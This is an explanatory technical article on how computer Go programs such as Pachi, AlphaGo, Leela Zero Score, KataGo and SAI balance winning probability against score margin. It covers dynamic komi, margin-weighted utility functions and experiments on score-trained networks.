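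In a comparison in Bouzy's lecture slides, a version that used wins and losses beat one that used the score by 65% to 35%, equivalent to about 108 Elo points. Doubling the number of simulated games from 100,000 gave 60% to 40%, or about 70 Elo points, so switching to wins and losses helped more than doubling the computing time. Bouzy typically ran a few hundred games for such tests, which leaves an uncertainty of around five percentage points either way.

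Bouzy also tried adding 45 points to the score of every simulated game that ended in a win. This version also beat the one that used only the score, 65% to 35%. So the improvement came from giving extra weight to winning and didn't require the program to ignore the margin.

Not every program played better when it used winning probability. In a footnote to *Monte Carlo Strategies for Computer Go*, Chaslot, Saito and colleagues (2006) report that averaging final scores made their program Mango stronger and that many factors seem to affect the choice, but they give no figures. This may be because a score contains more information than a win or loss, which matters more when a program can run few simulations. Under tournament conditions, Mango could run fewer than 20,000 simulations per evaluation.

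### Why averaging scores can mislead

A few huge wins in random games can outweigh many narrow losses. Suppose Black is choosing between a quiet move and an attack on a large white group, and runs 1,000 random games after each.

| Move | Random games won | Random games lost | Mean margin | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet move | 600, by 3.5 points | 400, by 2.5 points | +1.1 | 60% |
| Attack | 100, by 59.5 points | 900, by 4.5 points | +1.9 | 10% |

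The attack succeeds in the 100 games where White happens not to defend the group. These games contribute 5,950 points, more than the 4,050 that Black loses in the other 900. A program that averages scores therefore attacks, but a competent opponent defends the group and wins by 4.5 points. If the program counts wins instead, the 100 lucky games add only 100 wins, however large the margins.

Tree search reduces this problem but does not remove it. As the program runs more simulations, it finds White's defence and tries it more often, which lowers the average for the attack. But Go has too many positions for the program to find every defence in time, and the moves are still largely random beyond the stored part of the tree.

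### Slack moves and AlphaGo's endgames

A program that counts only wins gains nothing by avoiding slack moves. When it is well ahead, almost every reasonable move leads to a win in nearly all the simulated games, so small random differences determine which one it plays. Baudiš and Gailly (2012), in *PACHI*, report that their program Pachi often drifted towards half-point wins by playing moves people consider silly.

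When the program is behind, it gains nothing by keeping the loss small. Baudiš (2011), in *MCTS with Information Sharing*, points out that it looks for the move that wins the most simulated games. Ideally this would be a clever trap, but in practice it tends to be the move for which the random games are most misleading, and a good opponent can easily refute it. Coulom's 2007 slides describe Crazy Stone's style as "Win by 0.5, Lose by a lot". Like strategy A at the start, such a program looks weaker by mean margin than by win rate.

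DeepMind's AlphaGo made slack moves famous. DeepMind trained a neural network on self-play games to predict the winner from a position. The version that beat the Korean champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016 averaged this network's predictions with the wins and losses from fast simulated games, so the margin of victory did not affect its evaluation of a position.

In May 2017, a later version of AlphaGo played Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player, and won the first game by half a point, the smallest possible margin. Ke Jie, playing Black, had 184 points on the board to AlphaGo's 177, and komi brought AlphaGo to 184.5. AlphaGo had been further ahead and gave up points in the endgame. Because it wasn't trying to protect its margin, the final score is weak evidence of how close Ke Jie came to winning. Ke Jie resigned the other two games.

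### Whether slack moves lose games

Programmers disagreed about whether slack moves were harmless. The argument for leaving them alone is that simulated games already account for some of the program's fallibility, because they contain mistakes and a bigger lead survives more of them. If giving away three points were risky, the program would lose more simulated games after doing so and would choose another move.

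Cazenave's program Golois provides some evidence for this view. If it won all of its first 1,000 simulated games, it stopped searching and played the most-tested move with a perfect record, regardless of margin, as long as it had tried that move in more than 50 games. Cazenave reports that Golois never lost a won game this way, but warns that it could occasionally play losing moves if it relied on too few simulations. Winning every simulation is also a much stricter condition than winning 90% of them, the level at which many programs already began to play slack moves.

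Slack moves are risky because simulations can all make the same mistake. Suppose that every simulated game treats a dead group as alive and so overestimates the program's score by 6 points. The program appears to be ahead by 8.5 points but is really ahead by 2.5. It gives away 4 points because it still wins every simulation by 4.5, but it is now losing by 1.5. Running more simulations wouldn't reveal the mistake, but keeping the 4 points would have kept the program ahead.

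Go programs have lost games after playing slack endgame moves that gave up their leads a few points at a time. These losses show that slack moves can lose games, but not how often they do. A fair count would also have to include games in which trying to keep every point would have led the program into an unnecessary fight. AlphaGo's record doesn't show whether other programs can safely play slack moves, because a player that judges positions more accurately needs a smaller lead to be safe.

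In the comparisons, counting wins usually worked better than averaging points, and the success of win-counting programs led to a common rule that Go programs should ignore the margin altogether. This was an overstatement, because Bouzy's test of points plus a bonus had already shown that a program could use both wins and points. A large lead is also easier to recognise as a win than a small one when the simulations are unreliable. Programmers developed two ways to use the margin again without returning to averaging points.

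### Dynamic komi

The first was *dynamic komi*, which changes the komi inside the program's search so that the game looks closer than it is. The real komi stays the same. If a program is winning almost all its simulations, it can count as wins only those it wins by more than, say, 10 points.

Adding komi against itself helps a leading program distinguish between moves, because a small difference in points changes the win rate more when the win rate is near 50%. Suppose a program is 40 points ahead on average and its simulated scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20. A move that gains 2 points raises the win rate from 97.7% to 98.2%. If the program adds 40 points of komi against itself, the same move raises the win rate from 50% to 54%. Without the extra komi, the program would need about five times as many simulations to distinguish the two moves equally well.

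The disadvantage is that the program now optimises a proxy objective. It maximises its chance of winning by more than 40 points, so it may take risks when it could safely win by 30. Many programmers were sceptical of dynamic komi for reasons like this, although players who weren't programmers had long suggested it.

#### Baudiš's experiments

Baudiš tested three ways of setting the extra komi in Pachi. The simplest is for *handicap games*, in which the weaker player takes Black and starts with several stones already on the board. Black may win nearly all the early simulations even though the opponent is much stronger. The extra komi against Black at move *m* is

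$$K(m) = h\,n\left(1 - \frac{m}{M}\right)$$

where *n* is the number of handicap stones, *h* is the number of points per stone, and *M* is the move at which the extra komi runs out. Pachi did best with *h* around 7 and *M* around 200. With six stones, the extra komi starts at 42, falls to 21 by move 100 and disappears at move 200. A handicap stone is really worth about 14 points, so this removes only about half of Black's apparent advantage.

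The second method moves the komi towards the average score of the simulations, making smaller adjustments later in the game. With this method, Pachi won only 46% of games (±2 percentage points) against Pachi without dynamic komi.

The third method adjusts the komi by looking at the win rate:

- For the first 20 moves, Pachi uses the handicap formula.
- After that, it checks the win rate several times during each search. If Pachi is winning more than 50% of its simulations, it raises the komi against itself by a point.
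- If it is winning less than 45%, it lowers the komi by a point, and can even give itself imaginary points.
- If it has to lower a komi that was set against itself, it never goes back up to that level.

The last rule prevents the komi from moving back and forth near the end of the game, when one point can turn an almost certain win into an almost certain loss. Baudiš also limited the imaginary points to 30 and removed them once the game was 95% complete, so that Pachi could detect a lost position and resign.

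In games without a handicap, this third method beat ordinary Pachi at every time setting that Baudiš tested.

| Thinking time per game | Win rate against ordinary Pachi |
|---|---|
| 3.6 minutes | 54.2% ± 3.4 |
| 10 minutes | 55.6% ± 2.2 |
| 20 minutes | 59.4% ± 3.2 |
| 30 minutes | 58.3% ± 3.4 |

The results were much less clear against GNU Go, a program that used traditional methods. Pachi's win rate at the fastest setting was 27.3% without dynamic komi and 29.0% with it, a difference well within the margin of error. Based on other tests, Baudiš believed the small improvement was real.

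The benefit was clearer in handicap games. Both the formula and the win-rate method made Pachi stronger when it received handicap stones, but only the win-rate method helped when Pachi played White and gave them.

These experiments suggest that Pachi lost some games because it counted wins under the real komi, but they don't show that slack moves were responsible. When a program is behind, dynamic komi gives it an imaginary bonus, which lets it try to catch up gradually instead of playing a desperate move that is unlikely to work.

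#### Pachi's later settings

The win-rate method didn't last. Baudiš and Gailly wrote in the slides for their conference talk *Pachi* (2011) that the method had seemed promising but had problems when they gave the program more computing power. They also urged other researchers not to test programs against versions of themselves, because such tests can exaggerate an improvement. The strongest results for the win-rate method had come from tests of this kind.

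They replaced it with the handicap formula and a much higher threshold. After the handicap period, Pachi adds komi against itself only if it wins more than about 85% of its simulations, and tries to keep the win rate between 80% and 85%. The slides describe the result as "point-hungry in endgame".

The higher threshold keeps more of the program's original objective. Under the old settings, Pachi could be winning comfortably and still play as if it had slightly less than an even chance, which gave it a reason to gamble. Under the new settings, it plays for extra points only while it can reach the higher target in at least four out of five simulations. It can still take a small risk to win by more, but it has much less reason to take a large one.

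### Margin as a tie-break inside the search

The second way to bring back the margin is to make it a small part of each simulated game's value. A typical split gives 90% of the value to the result and 10% to a function that rises with the margin but levels off:

$$v = 0.9\,r + 0.1 \times \frac{1}{1 + e^{-m/s}}$$

Here *r* is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, *m* is the margin, and *s* determines how quickly extra points stop mattering. The values below use *s* = 10.

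| Margin | Value of a win | Value of a loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 0.951 | 0.049 |
| 10.5 points | 0.974 | 0.026 |
| 40.5 points | 0.998 | 0.002 |

The difference in value between losing and winning by half a point is about 0.90, while increasing a win from 0.5 to 40.5 points adds less than 0.05. If two moves win equally often, the program chooses the one that wins by more, so it no longer gives away points needlessly. In the earlier example, it still prefers the quiet move, which has an average value of 0.59, to the lucky attack, which averages 0.14.

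Levelling off matters as much as the small weight. For a program that is ahead, the first 10 extra points are worth almost as much as the next 30, so it has more reason to protect its lead than to gamble on a huge win. Suppose it can win by 10.5 for certain or try for 40.5 at the risk of losing by 10.5. It should try only if the chance of success is above

$$\frac{0.974 - 0.026}{0.998 - 0.026} \approx 97.5\%$$

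Unlike spread in Scrabble, the margin here isn't a strict tie-break, because the program will accept up to a 2.5% risk of losing to gain 30 points. With this formula, it will never risk more than about 5% for a larger win. Taking such risks could reduce its win rate if its simulations were perfectly accurate, but may be reasonable when they tend to overestimate small leads.

Pachi used a smaller weight, giving 4% of the value to the score and the rest to the result. Baudiš reports that the effect on its strength was small. He and Gailly later removed the score term because the new version of dynamic komi served the same purpose. KataGo, a later program, also used a small margin term and combined it with a neural network.

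## Leela Zero Score: a Go program trained only on the score

Pachi always put winning first and used points as a correction. Pasqualini and colleagues instead trained a modern self-taught program on the score alone. It was common folklore among Go programmers that this "does not work", and the experiment was meant to measure how much strength such a program would lose.

One good reason to train a program only on the score is that programs trained like AlphaZero play slack moves. This makes them poor for teaching the endgame, because a student can't tell from a slack move whether a better one was available. Another reason is that, under perfect play, maximising the margin would also secure the best possible result.

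### One change to Leela Zero

Leela Zero is an open-source Go program by Gian-Carlo Pascutto and other contributors that follows AlphaZero's method. It normally labels each self-play position 1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 if that player lost. Pasqualini and colleagues trained a version called Leela Zero Score (LZS) that instead used the final margin as the label, scaled down to fit the network's range.

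LZS played on a 9×9 board with a komi of 7.5. The two sides' points normally add up to 81, an odd number, so the difference between them before komi is also odd. White can therefore win by as little as half a point, and Black by as little as 1.5 points. If the scaling divides every margin by 88.5, the largest possible with this board and komi, the two targets compare as follows.

| Black's final margin | Win target | Score target |
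|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | −1 | −0.006 |
| +1.5 | +1 | +0.017 |
| +11.5 | +1 | +0.130 |
| +31.5 | +1 | +0.356 |

Between the first two rows, one point changes hands, which changes the winner. The win target changes by 2, its whole range, while the score target changes by 0.023. The last two rows differ only in the size of Black's win, but the score target changes ten times as much as it does between the first two.

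Training ran for about 700 cycles of 2,000 self-play games each, or about 1.4 million games in all. To replace the current best network, a new network still had to win at least 55% of 400 games against it. An equally strong network would pass this test by luck about one time in forty, so a network that had learned to win by more points, but no more often, would usually have failed.

### A plateau far below SAI

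A program's rating can climb for a long time just because each version beats the one before. To get an outside measure, Pasqualini and colleagues matched LZS networks against a panel of 32 networks from SAI, an offshoot of Leela Zero that learns from wins and losses. They played 207 matches of 20 games each and calculated Elo ratings from these games and earlier ones between panel networks.

LZS learned to play Go, but its rating stayed below SAI's throughout training. After about 200,000 self-play games, the gap remained roughly constant at about 1,500 Elo points. LZS also stopped improving early. The builders enlarged its network for the last time after 900,000 games, and the next 400,000 games brought no real gain, so a lack of network capacity probably wasn't the cause.

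The best LZS network had these results against four SAI networks. The last column gives the Elo formula's prediction for a player rated 3,000.

| SAI network's rating (approximate) | LZS win rate | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 98.5% | 99.7% |
| 2,500 | 92.5% | 94.7% |
| 3,000 | 48% | 50% |
| 3,500 | 15.5% | 5.3% |

LZS was therefore about as strong as the third network, but it won almost three times as many games against the fourth as its rating would suggest. Its win rate fell between the two networks as if they were about 280 Elo points apart instead of 500. Pasqualini and colleagues used the Elo formula, not actual games, to calculate from the gap of 1,500 points that the best LZS would beat the best SAI less than once in 5,000 games. If the ratings exaggerate that whole gap to the same degree, LZS would win about one game in 130. LZS would still be much weaker than SAI, but "one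 in 5,000" is much more precise than the evidence allows.

LZS also played 15 games against a strong human amateur and lost 14. The amateur commented that, in balanced positions, LZS often tried to gain more points when a modest move would have kept the game under control, and that it seemed unable to give up points to improve its chance of winning.

Pasqualini and colleagues compared the programs by wins and Elo, but LZS might have looked better if they had compared average score margins, since it was trained on the score. A player that wins 15.5% of its games has a positive mean margin only if its average win is more than about 5.5 times as large as its average loss. This is unlikely but possible against an opponent that, like Crazy Stone, wins narrowly and loses heavily. Playing the same matches to the end and averaging the margins would show whether LZS did better by that measure.

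### Why a score target makes a weaker winner

Pasqualini and colleagues attribute the weakness to the score target, which gives every point the same weight even though a single point can decide a close game but not one with a 30-point lead.

Training penalises the square of the network's error, and the prediction with the lowest average squared error is the mean. A network trained on wins and losses therefore learns something equivalent to the chance of winning, while one trained on scores learns the mean margin. Both are averages over self-play games, in which the program makes mistakes. Suppose Black always wins by 1.5 points from one position, and from another wins by 31.5 half the time and loses by 28.5 the other half. The mean margin is 1.5 in both, so LZS would rate them equally. A program trained on wins and losses would give Black a 100% chance of winning from the first position and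 50% from the second.

Maximising the mean margin also explains why LZS wouldn't sacrifice points. Suppose White is ahead by 6.5 points, but one group has a weakness that loses White 20 points in 5% of games. White can remove the weakness with a move that gives up 2 points. The weakness loses only 1 point on average, so a player who maximises the mean margin ignores it and loses 5% of the time. A player who maximises the chance of winning gives up the 2 points and wins by 4.5. This is much the same mistake that Go Intellect made in the FOST Cup, although nobody had programmed LZS to count territory.

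#### The preference for uncertainty

The revised version of the study, *Score vs. winrate in score-based games* (Metta, 2023), adds a theoretical argument. It replaces the complexity of Go with a random environment and shows that a losing player who maximises the chance of winning chooses moves that increase the variance of the score. The earlier discussion of bell-curve margins gave the same reason for gambling when behind.

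The right spread can even be worth a lower mean margin, as these figures for bell-curve margins illustrate.

| Situation | Option | Mean margin | Standard deviation | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead | Keep fighting | +6 | 6 | 84% |
| Ahead | Simplify | +5 | 4 | 89% |
| Behind | Play normally | −6 | 6 | 16% |
| Behind | Invade | −8 | 12 | 25% |

A score player keeps fighting when ahead and plays normally when behind. Both choices are wrong for a player who wants to win.

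The argument fits the amateur's comments poorly when the mean margin is exactly zero, because in this model the player then wins half the time whatever the spread. But maximising score and maximising win rate can favour different moves as soon as the moves differ slightly in mean margin. A greedy move with a mean of +2 and a standard deviation of 20 wins 54% of the time, while a solid move with a mean of +1 and a standard deviation of 4 wins 60%. The score player picks the greedy move for one extra point of average margin, which is what the amateur saw.

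Go isn't random, so the argument relies on fallible players treating it as if it were. Metta proposes that the uncertainty of a position then takes the place of random variation in the score. The evidence for this step is a test in an AlphaZero-like program with the help of a human expert. The test makes the hypothesis plausible, but we can't tell from an expert's judgement of particular positions how much of a 1,500-point gap it explains.

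### Bad choices or bad learning

The experiment doesn't separate two possible explanations for LZS's weakness. LZS may have predicted scores well but chosen the wrong moves because it was maximising its score rather than its chance of winning. Or training on the score may have made it worse at judging positions, in which case it would also have been weak at collecting points.

The argument about uncertainty concerns the choice of moves, but training on the score could also harm learning. With a squared penalty, an error of 20 points in a game that was decided long ago counts a hundred times as much as an error of 2 points in a close one. Much of the training may therefore go towards predicting the size of big wins. But the extra information in a score should help a network learn, and it isn't obvious in advance which effect is larger.

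The early plateau suggests that something went wrong with learning. A program that kept improving at judging positions should keep getting stronger for some time, even if always preferring the greedy move held it back. The promotion rule may have contributed. In Leela Zero's method, the current best network generates the self-play games, so if new networks improved only in points and failed the promotion test, LZS would have kept learning from games of the same quality. But the rule also favoured whichever score-trained networks happened to win most, so LZS might have been even weaker without it.

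#### Settings made for a different target

LZS inherited its *hyperparameters*, the settings chosen before training, from programs that learn from wins. This may be the experiment's most serious weakness, because at least two of these settings depend on the size of the values.

One controls exploration, through the bonus that the search adds to the average value of seldom-tried moves. Suppose one move wins 50% of the time and another 60%. On a scale from −1 to 1, their values differ by 0.2. If scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, the same difference in strength corresponds to about 2.5 points of mean margin, or 0.029 after dividing by 88.5. The better move's advantage is a seventh as large, but the exploration bonus hasn't changed, so the search would spread its effort over more moves and take longer to settle on the better one.

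The other setting balances the network's two tasks, predicting moves and predicting values. In an even game, the win target has a variance of about 1. A margin with a standard deviation of 15 points has a variance of (15/88.5)² ≈ 0.029 after scaling, about 35 times smaller. If the builders add the move and value errors with the old weights, training will do much less to improve the value predictions.

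These figures depend on the assumed scaling and spreads, but any scaling that fits large margins into the same range compresses small ones. Some of LZS's weakness could therefore come from adjustable settings rather than from training on points.

### What a fair test would need

SAI isn't an exact control for LZS either, because the two programs differ in more than their training target. SAI learns from wins and losses, and it also has a different value output, designed to estimate the chance of winning at different komi values. Ordinary Leela Zero, trained from scratch on the same board with the same number of games, would be a closer match.

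The study also includes only one LZS training run. Self-play runs with identical settings can turn out differently, and it's impossible to tell from a single run how much they vary. A gap of 1,500 points seems too large to be due to chance, but chance could well have affected the exact level at which LZS stalled. One win in 15 games against a human is compatible with a true win rate anywhere from under 1% to about 32%, and all 15 games were against the same opponent.

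The effect on a full-sized 19×19 board is hard to predict. The larger board has room for more separate fights, whose gains and losses partly cancel out, so a single gamble is less likely to decide the game. But the game is also longer, which gives a greedy player more chances to risk a safe lead.

A controlled comparison would train several networks on each target, with the same architecture and number of games. The researchers would tune the exploration and error weights separately for each target and use the same promotion rule for both, or none. They would then play both groups against outside opponents and report the win rate and the mean margin. If the score-trained networks lost more games but had better margins, that would suggest they were choosing moves that favoured margin over winning. If they did worse on both measures, they probably learned less.

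A single network that predicts the probability of each final score can be used to test the objective's effect on move choice alone, with less computation. Two versions of the search use the network, one maximising the chance of winning and the other maximising the mean score. Because they share a network, any difference between them can't come from training. KataGo's network already comes close to this, since it predicts the winner as well as the mean and variance of the final score, according to David Wu's paper on the program, *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019).

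Scopus lists seven publications that cite Metta, though repeating the experiment would take 1.4 million games of self-play. Two earlier studies bear on how far its conclusion extends. *Self-Play Learning Without a Reward Metric* (2019) modified AlphaZero so that users only have to rank the possible outcomes, without deciding how many points a win is worth. The modified program learned optimal play in a sample game in about the same time as AlphaZero. This doesn't contradict the LZS result, because once a program plays optimally, its own errors no longer create a conflict between winning and maximising the margin, and LZS never came close to optimal play on a 9×9 Go board.

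Wu's paper also limits the conclusion, for a different reason. KataGo is rewarded for points as well as for winning, but the reward for points levels off as the margin moves away from a chosen centre. An unlikely chance of a huge gain is therefore worth little, whereas LZS's target counted the thirtieth point of a lead as much as the first. The argument against that target applies to making equally weighted points the only goal, and it leaves open whether a program can learn from the score in some other way.

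## KataGo and SAI: adding the margin to the win

Leela Zero Score learned only from points. Winning is still the main goal for KataGo and SAI, but both also use the margin. David Wu's KataGo adds a limited reward for points, while SAI estimates the margin from its win rates at different values of komi.

### KataGo's utility function

When a game ends with margin *x*, its utility in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* is

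$$u(x) = \operatorname{sign}(x) + c\cdot\frac{2}{\pi}\arctan\left(\frac{x - x_0}{b}\right)$$

The first term is the result, 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The second is the reward for points. The arctangent rises with the margin but levels off at π/2, so the factor 2/π keeps the whole term between −*c* and *c*. Wu set *c* to 0.5 for the first two days of KataGo's 19-day main training run and to 0.4 for the rest. KataGo's example configuration file has its own defaults, which users can change, so the same network can play with more or less weight on points.

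The width of the board, *b*, sets the scale. Ten points are a larger share of a 9×9 board than of a 19×19 one. With *c* = 0.4, scoring 10 points above *x*₀ adds 0.21 on the 9×9 board and 0.12 on the 19×19 board.

The centre of the curve, *x*₀, is the margin the network predicts at the start of each search. On a 19×19 board, finishing above that prediction adds the following amounts.

| Points above *x*₀ | Added utility |
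|---|---|
| 5 | 0.066 |
| 10 | 0.123 |
| 20 | 0.207 |
| 40 | 0.287 |
| 100 | 0.352 |

The first 20 points add 0.207 and the next 20 add only 0.080. Wu chose a curve that flattens so that KataGo would pursue likely improvements close to the prediction rather than unlikely huge gains. The curve also flattens in the other direction, so a small chance of losing many points doesn't make the program reject a good move.

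Without recentring, extra points would count for little once KataGo was far ahead or behind. Suppose it is 60.5 points ahead and can gain 10 more. If the curve were always centred on zero, those points would add only 0.010, because the curve is nearly flat there. With the centre at 60.5, they add 0.123, about twelve times as much. The same holds when the program is 60 points behind, which is roughly where a strong player begins a game with several handicap stones. Recentring also makes the value of a win depend on the predicted margin. A win by 20.5 is worth 1.21 if the network predicted a win by 0.5, and exactly 1 if it predicted 20.5.

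KataGo's search rarely reaches the end of the game, so it has to estimate the average utility of unfinished positions. The network predicts the chance of winning, which gives the first term. It also predicts the mean and variance of the final margin. To get the second term, KataGo assumes the margin follows a bell curve with that mean and variance and looks up the term's average value in a precomputed table.

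### How much risk the formula accepts

Suppose KataGo can win by 0.5 points for certain, or gamble on a move that wins by 20.5 or loses by 0.5. The board is 19×19, *c* is 0.4, and the network predicted a win by 0.5 at the start of the search.

The certain win is worth 1, because the margin equals *x*₀ and the second term is zero. The other two outcomes are worth

$$u(20.5) = 1 + 0.4\cdot\frac{2}{\pi}\arctan\frac{20}{19} = 1.207$$

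$$u(-0.5) = -1 + 0.4\cdot\frac{2}{\pi}\arctan\frac{-1}{19} = -1.013$$

If *p* is the chance that the gamble loses, the gamble's average value is (1 − *p*) × 1.207 − *p* × 1.013. This equals 1, the value of the certain win, when *p* is 0.207/2.220, or about 9.3%. KataGo therefore gambles if the risk of losing is below about 9.3% and otherwise takes the certain win.

| Agent | Certain win by 0.5 | Win by 20.5 | Loss by 0.5 | Highest risk accepted |
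|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win only | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0% |
| KataGo's formula | 1 | 1.207 | −1.013 | 9.3% |
| Margin only | 0.5 | 20.5 | −0.5 | 95.2% |

The margin-only agent's limit comes from the same calculation, 20/21. It would accept a gamble that loses nineteen times in twenty.

KataGo is much closer to the win-only agent, but the 9% risk of losing it accepts is still substantial. The formula that gave 90% of the value to the result and 10% to the margin would accept about 4% here. With the *c* of 0.5 from the first two days of training, KataGo would have accepted about 11%. As long as the curve is centred on the safe result, KataGo would not accept a risk above 0.4/2.4, or one in six, however large the possible win.

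As with the 90–10 formula, such risks may be reasonable if the program tends to overestimate small leads.

### Points behind and expected margin

A program that mainly maximises its chance of winning can have an expected margin quite different from the number of points it is behind. Wu, who posts as lightvector, gives an example in the forum thread *Can We Stop Calling Kata "scoreMean" Points?*. A simple move loses by about 4 points with near certainty, while a complicated one gives a slim chance of winning but usually loses by much more. The program picks the complicated move, and if it plays the position out against itself 100 times, it loses by 20 points on average. The 20 is an accurate forecast of the margin, but the 4 is more useful to a player who wants to know how bad the position is.

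KataGo's users had been reading its predicted final score as the change in komi that would make the game even. Wu proposed training the network to predict that change as well, which would make self-play several percent less efficient. Users would see the new number instead of the predicted score, but he kept the predicted score in the utility function because he worried that replacing it would break the mathematical basis for adding the win and score terms together.

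That caution makes sense, because *u*(*x*) assigns a value to margins that actually occur, and the average has to run over those margins.

### Whether the margin term makes KataGo stronger

Wu rewards KataGo for points to make it more useful for analysing human games and to improve its handicap play. According to KataGo's description of its features, rewarding points also reduces slack play in won endgames.

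Wu's published experiments don't test whether the term also raises the win rate in even games. He repeated about the first two days of training several times, leaving out different techniques, but no run removed the reward for points.

One run did remove the network's *predictions* of the final score and of who would own each point on the board. After two days it was rated 1,139 Elo, compared with 1,329 for the full version, and it needed 1.65 times as much training to reach the same strength. Wu's explanation is that the network can't learn from a loss alone what it misjudged. If it also predicts ownership, a mistake about one corner produces a large error in that corner. This measured gain comes from predicting the score and ownership, which a program can do even if its only objective is to win. The run removed both predictions together, so the score's share of the 190 Elo is unknown.

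There are only impressions of how the reward itself affects play. Wu thought that giving points substantial weight seemed to help, contrary to what programmers had learned from older Go programs. He suggested that once the winner is clear, a program rewarded only for winning has almost nothing left to learn from the game, while one also rewarded for points still gets a useful signal. Partly for this reason, KataGo plays its training games to the end, even when AlphaZero would have resigned.

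KataGo's record at least shows that rewarding points doesn't prevent a program from becoming very strong. It beat the final version of ELF OpenGo, Facebook's reproduction of AlphaZero, in 239 of 400 games with equal numbers of simulations, a lead of 69 ± 36 Elo. KataGo had used about a fiftieth as much computation for self-play. The two programs differ in so many ways that the match is weak evidence about the effect of any single difference.

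KataGo's handicap games don't isolate the effect either. In 2026 Shin Jin-seo, one of the world's best players, beat KataGo 2–1 with a two-stone handicap, but nobody knows how a win-only KataGo would have done in Shin's place, as the favourite.

Two details of KataGo's training may help explain why Leela Zero Score (LZS) was so weak. KataGo had a looser promotion test, in which a new network had to win only 100 of 200 games against the current one, so a network that had improved at collecting points but not at winning would still pass about half the time. KataGo also later stopped using a fixed exploration bonus. According to KataGo's page on newer methods, the best size for the bonus doubles if all differences in utility double, so since June 2021 the program has scaled the bonus to the spread of utilities found in the search. Together with another change that gives less weight to uncertain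 evaluations, this added about 75 Elo, or 50 compared with the best fixed bonus. Scaling the bonus should matter most for a program like LZS, which had a fixed bonus and squeezed its margins into a narrow range.

### Win rates at many values of komi

A network trained on wins and losses at one komi knows nothing about how secure a win is. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Labelled Value Networks for Computer Go*, built a network that predicts the chance of winning at 41 values of komi, from −12.5 to 27.5. (Neither Wu is KataGo's author.)

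Each self-play game was labelled with the result it would have had at every komi. If Black finished 3 points ahead on the board, the game counted as a win for Black at a komi of 2.5 or less and a loss at 3.5 or more. In one position from a game that ended this way, the network had given Black a 60% chance of winning at a komi of 2.5, 51% at 4.5 and 34% at the real komi of 7.5. The komi at which Black's chance falls to 50% estimates Black's lead on the board, here about 5 points. Near the end of human games, such estimates were within 3 points of the true score about 75% of the time.

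In the Go program CGI, a network that predicted win rates for many komi values and the owner of each point won 67.6% of 500 games against a plain version that predicted only one win rate. A version with many komi values but no ownership prediction won 60.4%. When these two versions played each other, the one with ownership won 52.8%, with an uncertainty of 4.4 percentage points, so predicting ownership may have added nothing.

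Both versions still chose moves by their chance of winning at the real komi. As in Wu's experiment with KataGo, information about points helped even though the program didn't choose moves to maximise them.

Wu and colleagues then used the 41 win rates to adjust the komi inside the search, a more responsive form of dynamic komi. The program gave handicap stones to an earlier version of itself and played 250 games at each handicap.

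| Handicap | Win rate, real komi | Win rate, adjusted komi |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.8% | 83.2% |
| 1 stone | 74.0% | 80.0% |
| 2 stones | 50.0% | 57.2% |
| 3 stones | 30.4% | 41.6% |
| 4 stones | 10.8% | 18.4% |

Each figure has an uncertainty of 4 to 6 percentage points, so the gain in even games could easily be chance. The gains at three and four stones are harder to attribute to chance. These results are better evidence than anything published on KataGo that taking points into account helps a program win handicap games, although the method differs from KataGo's.

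### SAI: learning the margin from wins and losses

The 41 labels encode the final margin, which is the komi at which they switch from win to loss. *SAI* (Morandin, Amato and colleagues, 2019) gave its network only the result of each game at the komi actually played.

Their network describes each position with two numbers, α and β, and calculates the chance of winning with *x* bonus points as

$$\tau(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\alpha + x)}}$$

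α is the player's expected lead on the board, before komi, and β measures how certain that lead is. *x* is normally the komi for White and minus the komi for Black.

Suppose White is 4.5 points behind on the board and receives a komi of 7.5, for an expected lead of 3. If β is 0.5, as it might be with fights still to come, White wins 82% of the time. If β is 2, because the position is nearly settled, White wins 99.8%. If White then loses 4 points, the chance of winning drops to 38% in the unsettled position and 12% in the settled one. So the curve shows both who is likely to win and how many points that player can lose and still be likely to win.

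Results at a single komi aren't enough to learn both the lead and β. A 75% chance of winning fits a lead of 2.2 points with β = 0.5 just as well as a lead of 0.55 with β = 2. SAI's training therefore *branched* some games. Each position had a 2% chance of becoming the start of a new game, with the komi reset so that the network estimated even chances. The network then trained on lopsided positions under a komi that made them close, and learned the komi at which the win rate crosses 50%. In earlier work on a 7×7 board, it didn't learn accurate margins without branching.

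With branching, SAI's estimates near the end of 7×7 games were typically within half a point of the true score. Its estimate of the fair komi was 9, which matches professional players' analysis. On 9×9, two separate training runs gave a fair komi of about 7. The first run used about 1.5 million games, roughly as many as LZS.

#### Trading wins for points

SAI can use the curve to pursue a larger margin without retraining. When it is ahead, it subtracts a penalty from its score and averages its chance of winning over a range of such penalties. Two settings, λ and μ, fix the ends of the range. A setting of 0 gives no penalty, 1 gives a penalty large enough to make the position even, and 0.5 gives one that lowers a 90% chance of winning to 70%, halfway to 50%. With both settings at 1, SAI always treats the game as even and plays for every point.

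Morandin and colleagues tried several settings with three strong networks. In the games below, the networks played White and applied the penalty only when their chance of winning was above 50%. The opponents were the same networks playing only to win, and a much weaker network called W3.

| λ, μ | Win rate against itself | Mean margin of wins | Win rate against W3 | Mean margin of wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
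| 0, 0 (win only) | 69.2% | 8.9 | 97.2% | 7.5 |
| 0.5, 0 | 64.2% | 17.5 | 97.7% | 17.7 |
| 1, 0 | 60.8% | 18.7 | 95.5% | 24.2 |
| 1, 0.5 | 52.5% | 22.4 | 90.7% | 36.2 |

(White wins more than half the games in the first row because a komi of 7.5 is slightly too generous on this board.)

How much win rate an agent gives up for extra points depends on its opponent. Against W3, the mildest setting added 10 points to the average win with no measurable drop in win rate. Against an equally strong opponent, it added almost 9 points but lowered the win rate by 5 percentage points. A strong player can safely take extra points from a weak one because it will have other chances to win if a move goes wrong.

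The margins cover only the games that SAI won, which makes the greedy settings look better. A player that gambles may also lose by more, and those losses would lower its mean margin over all games.

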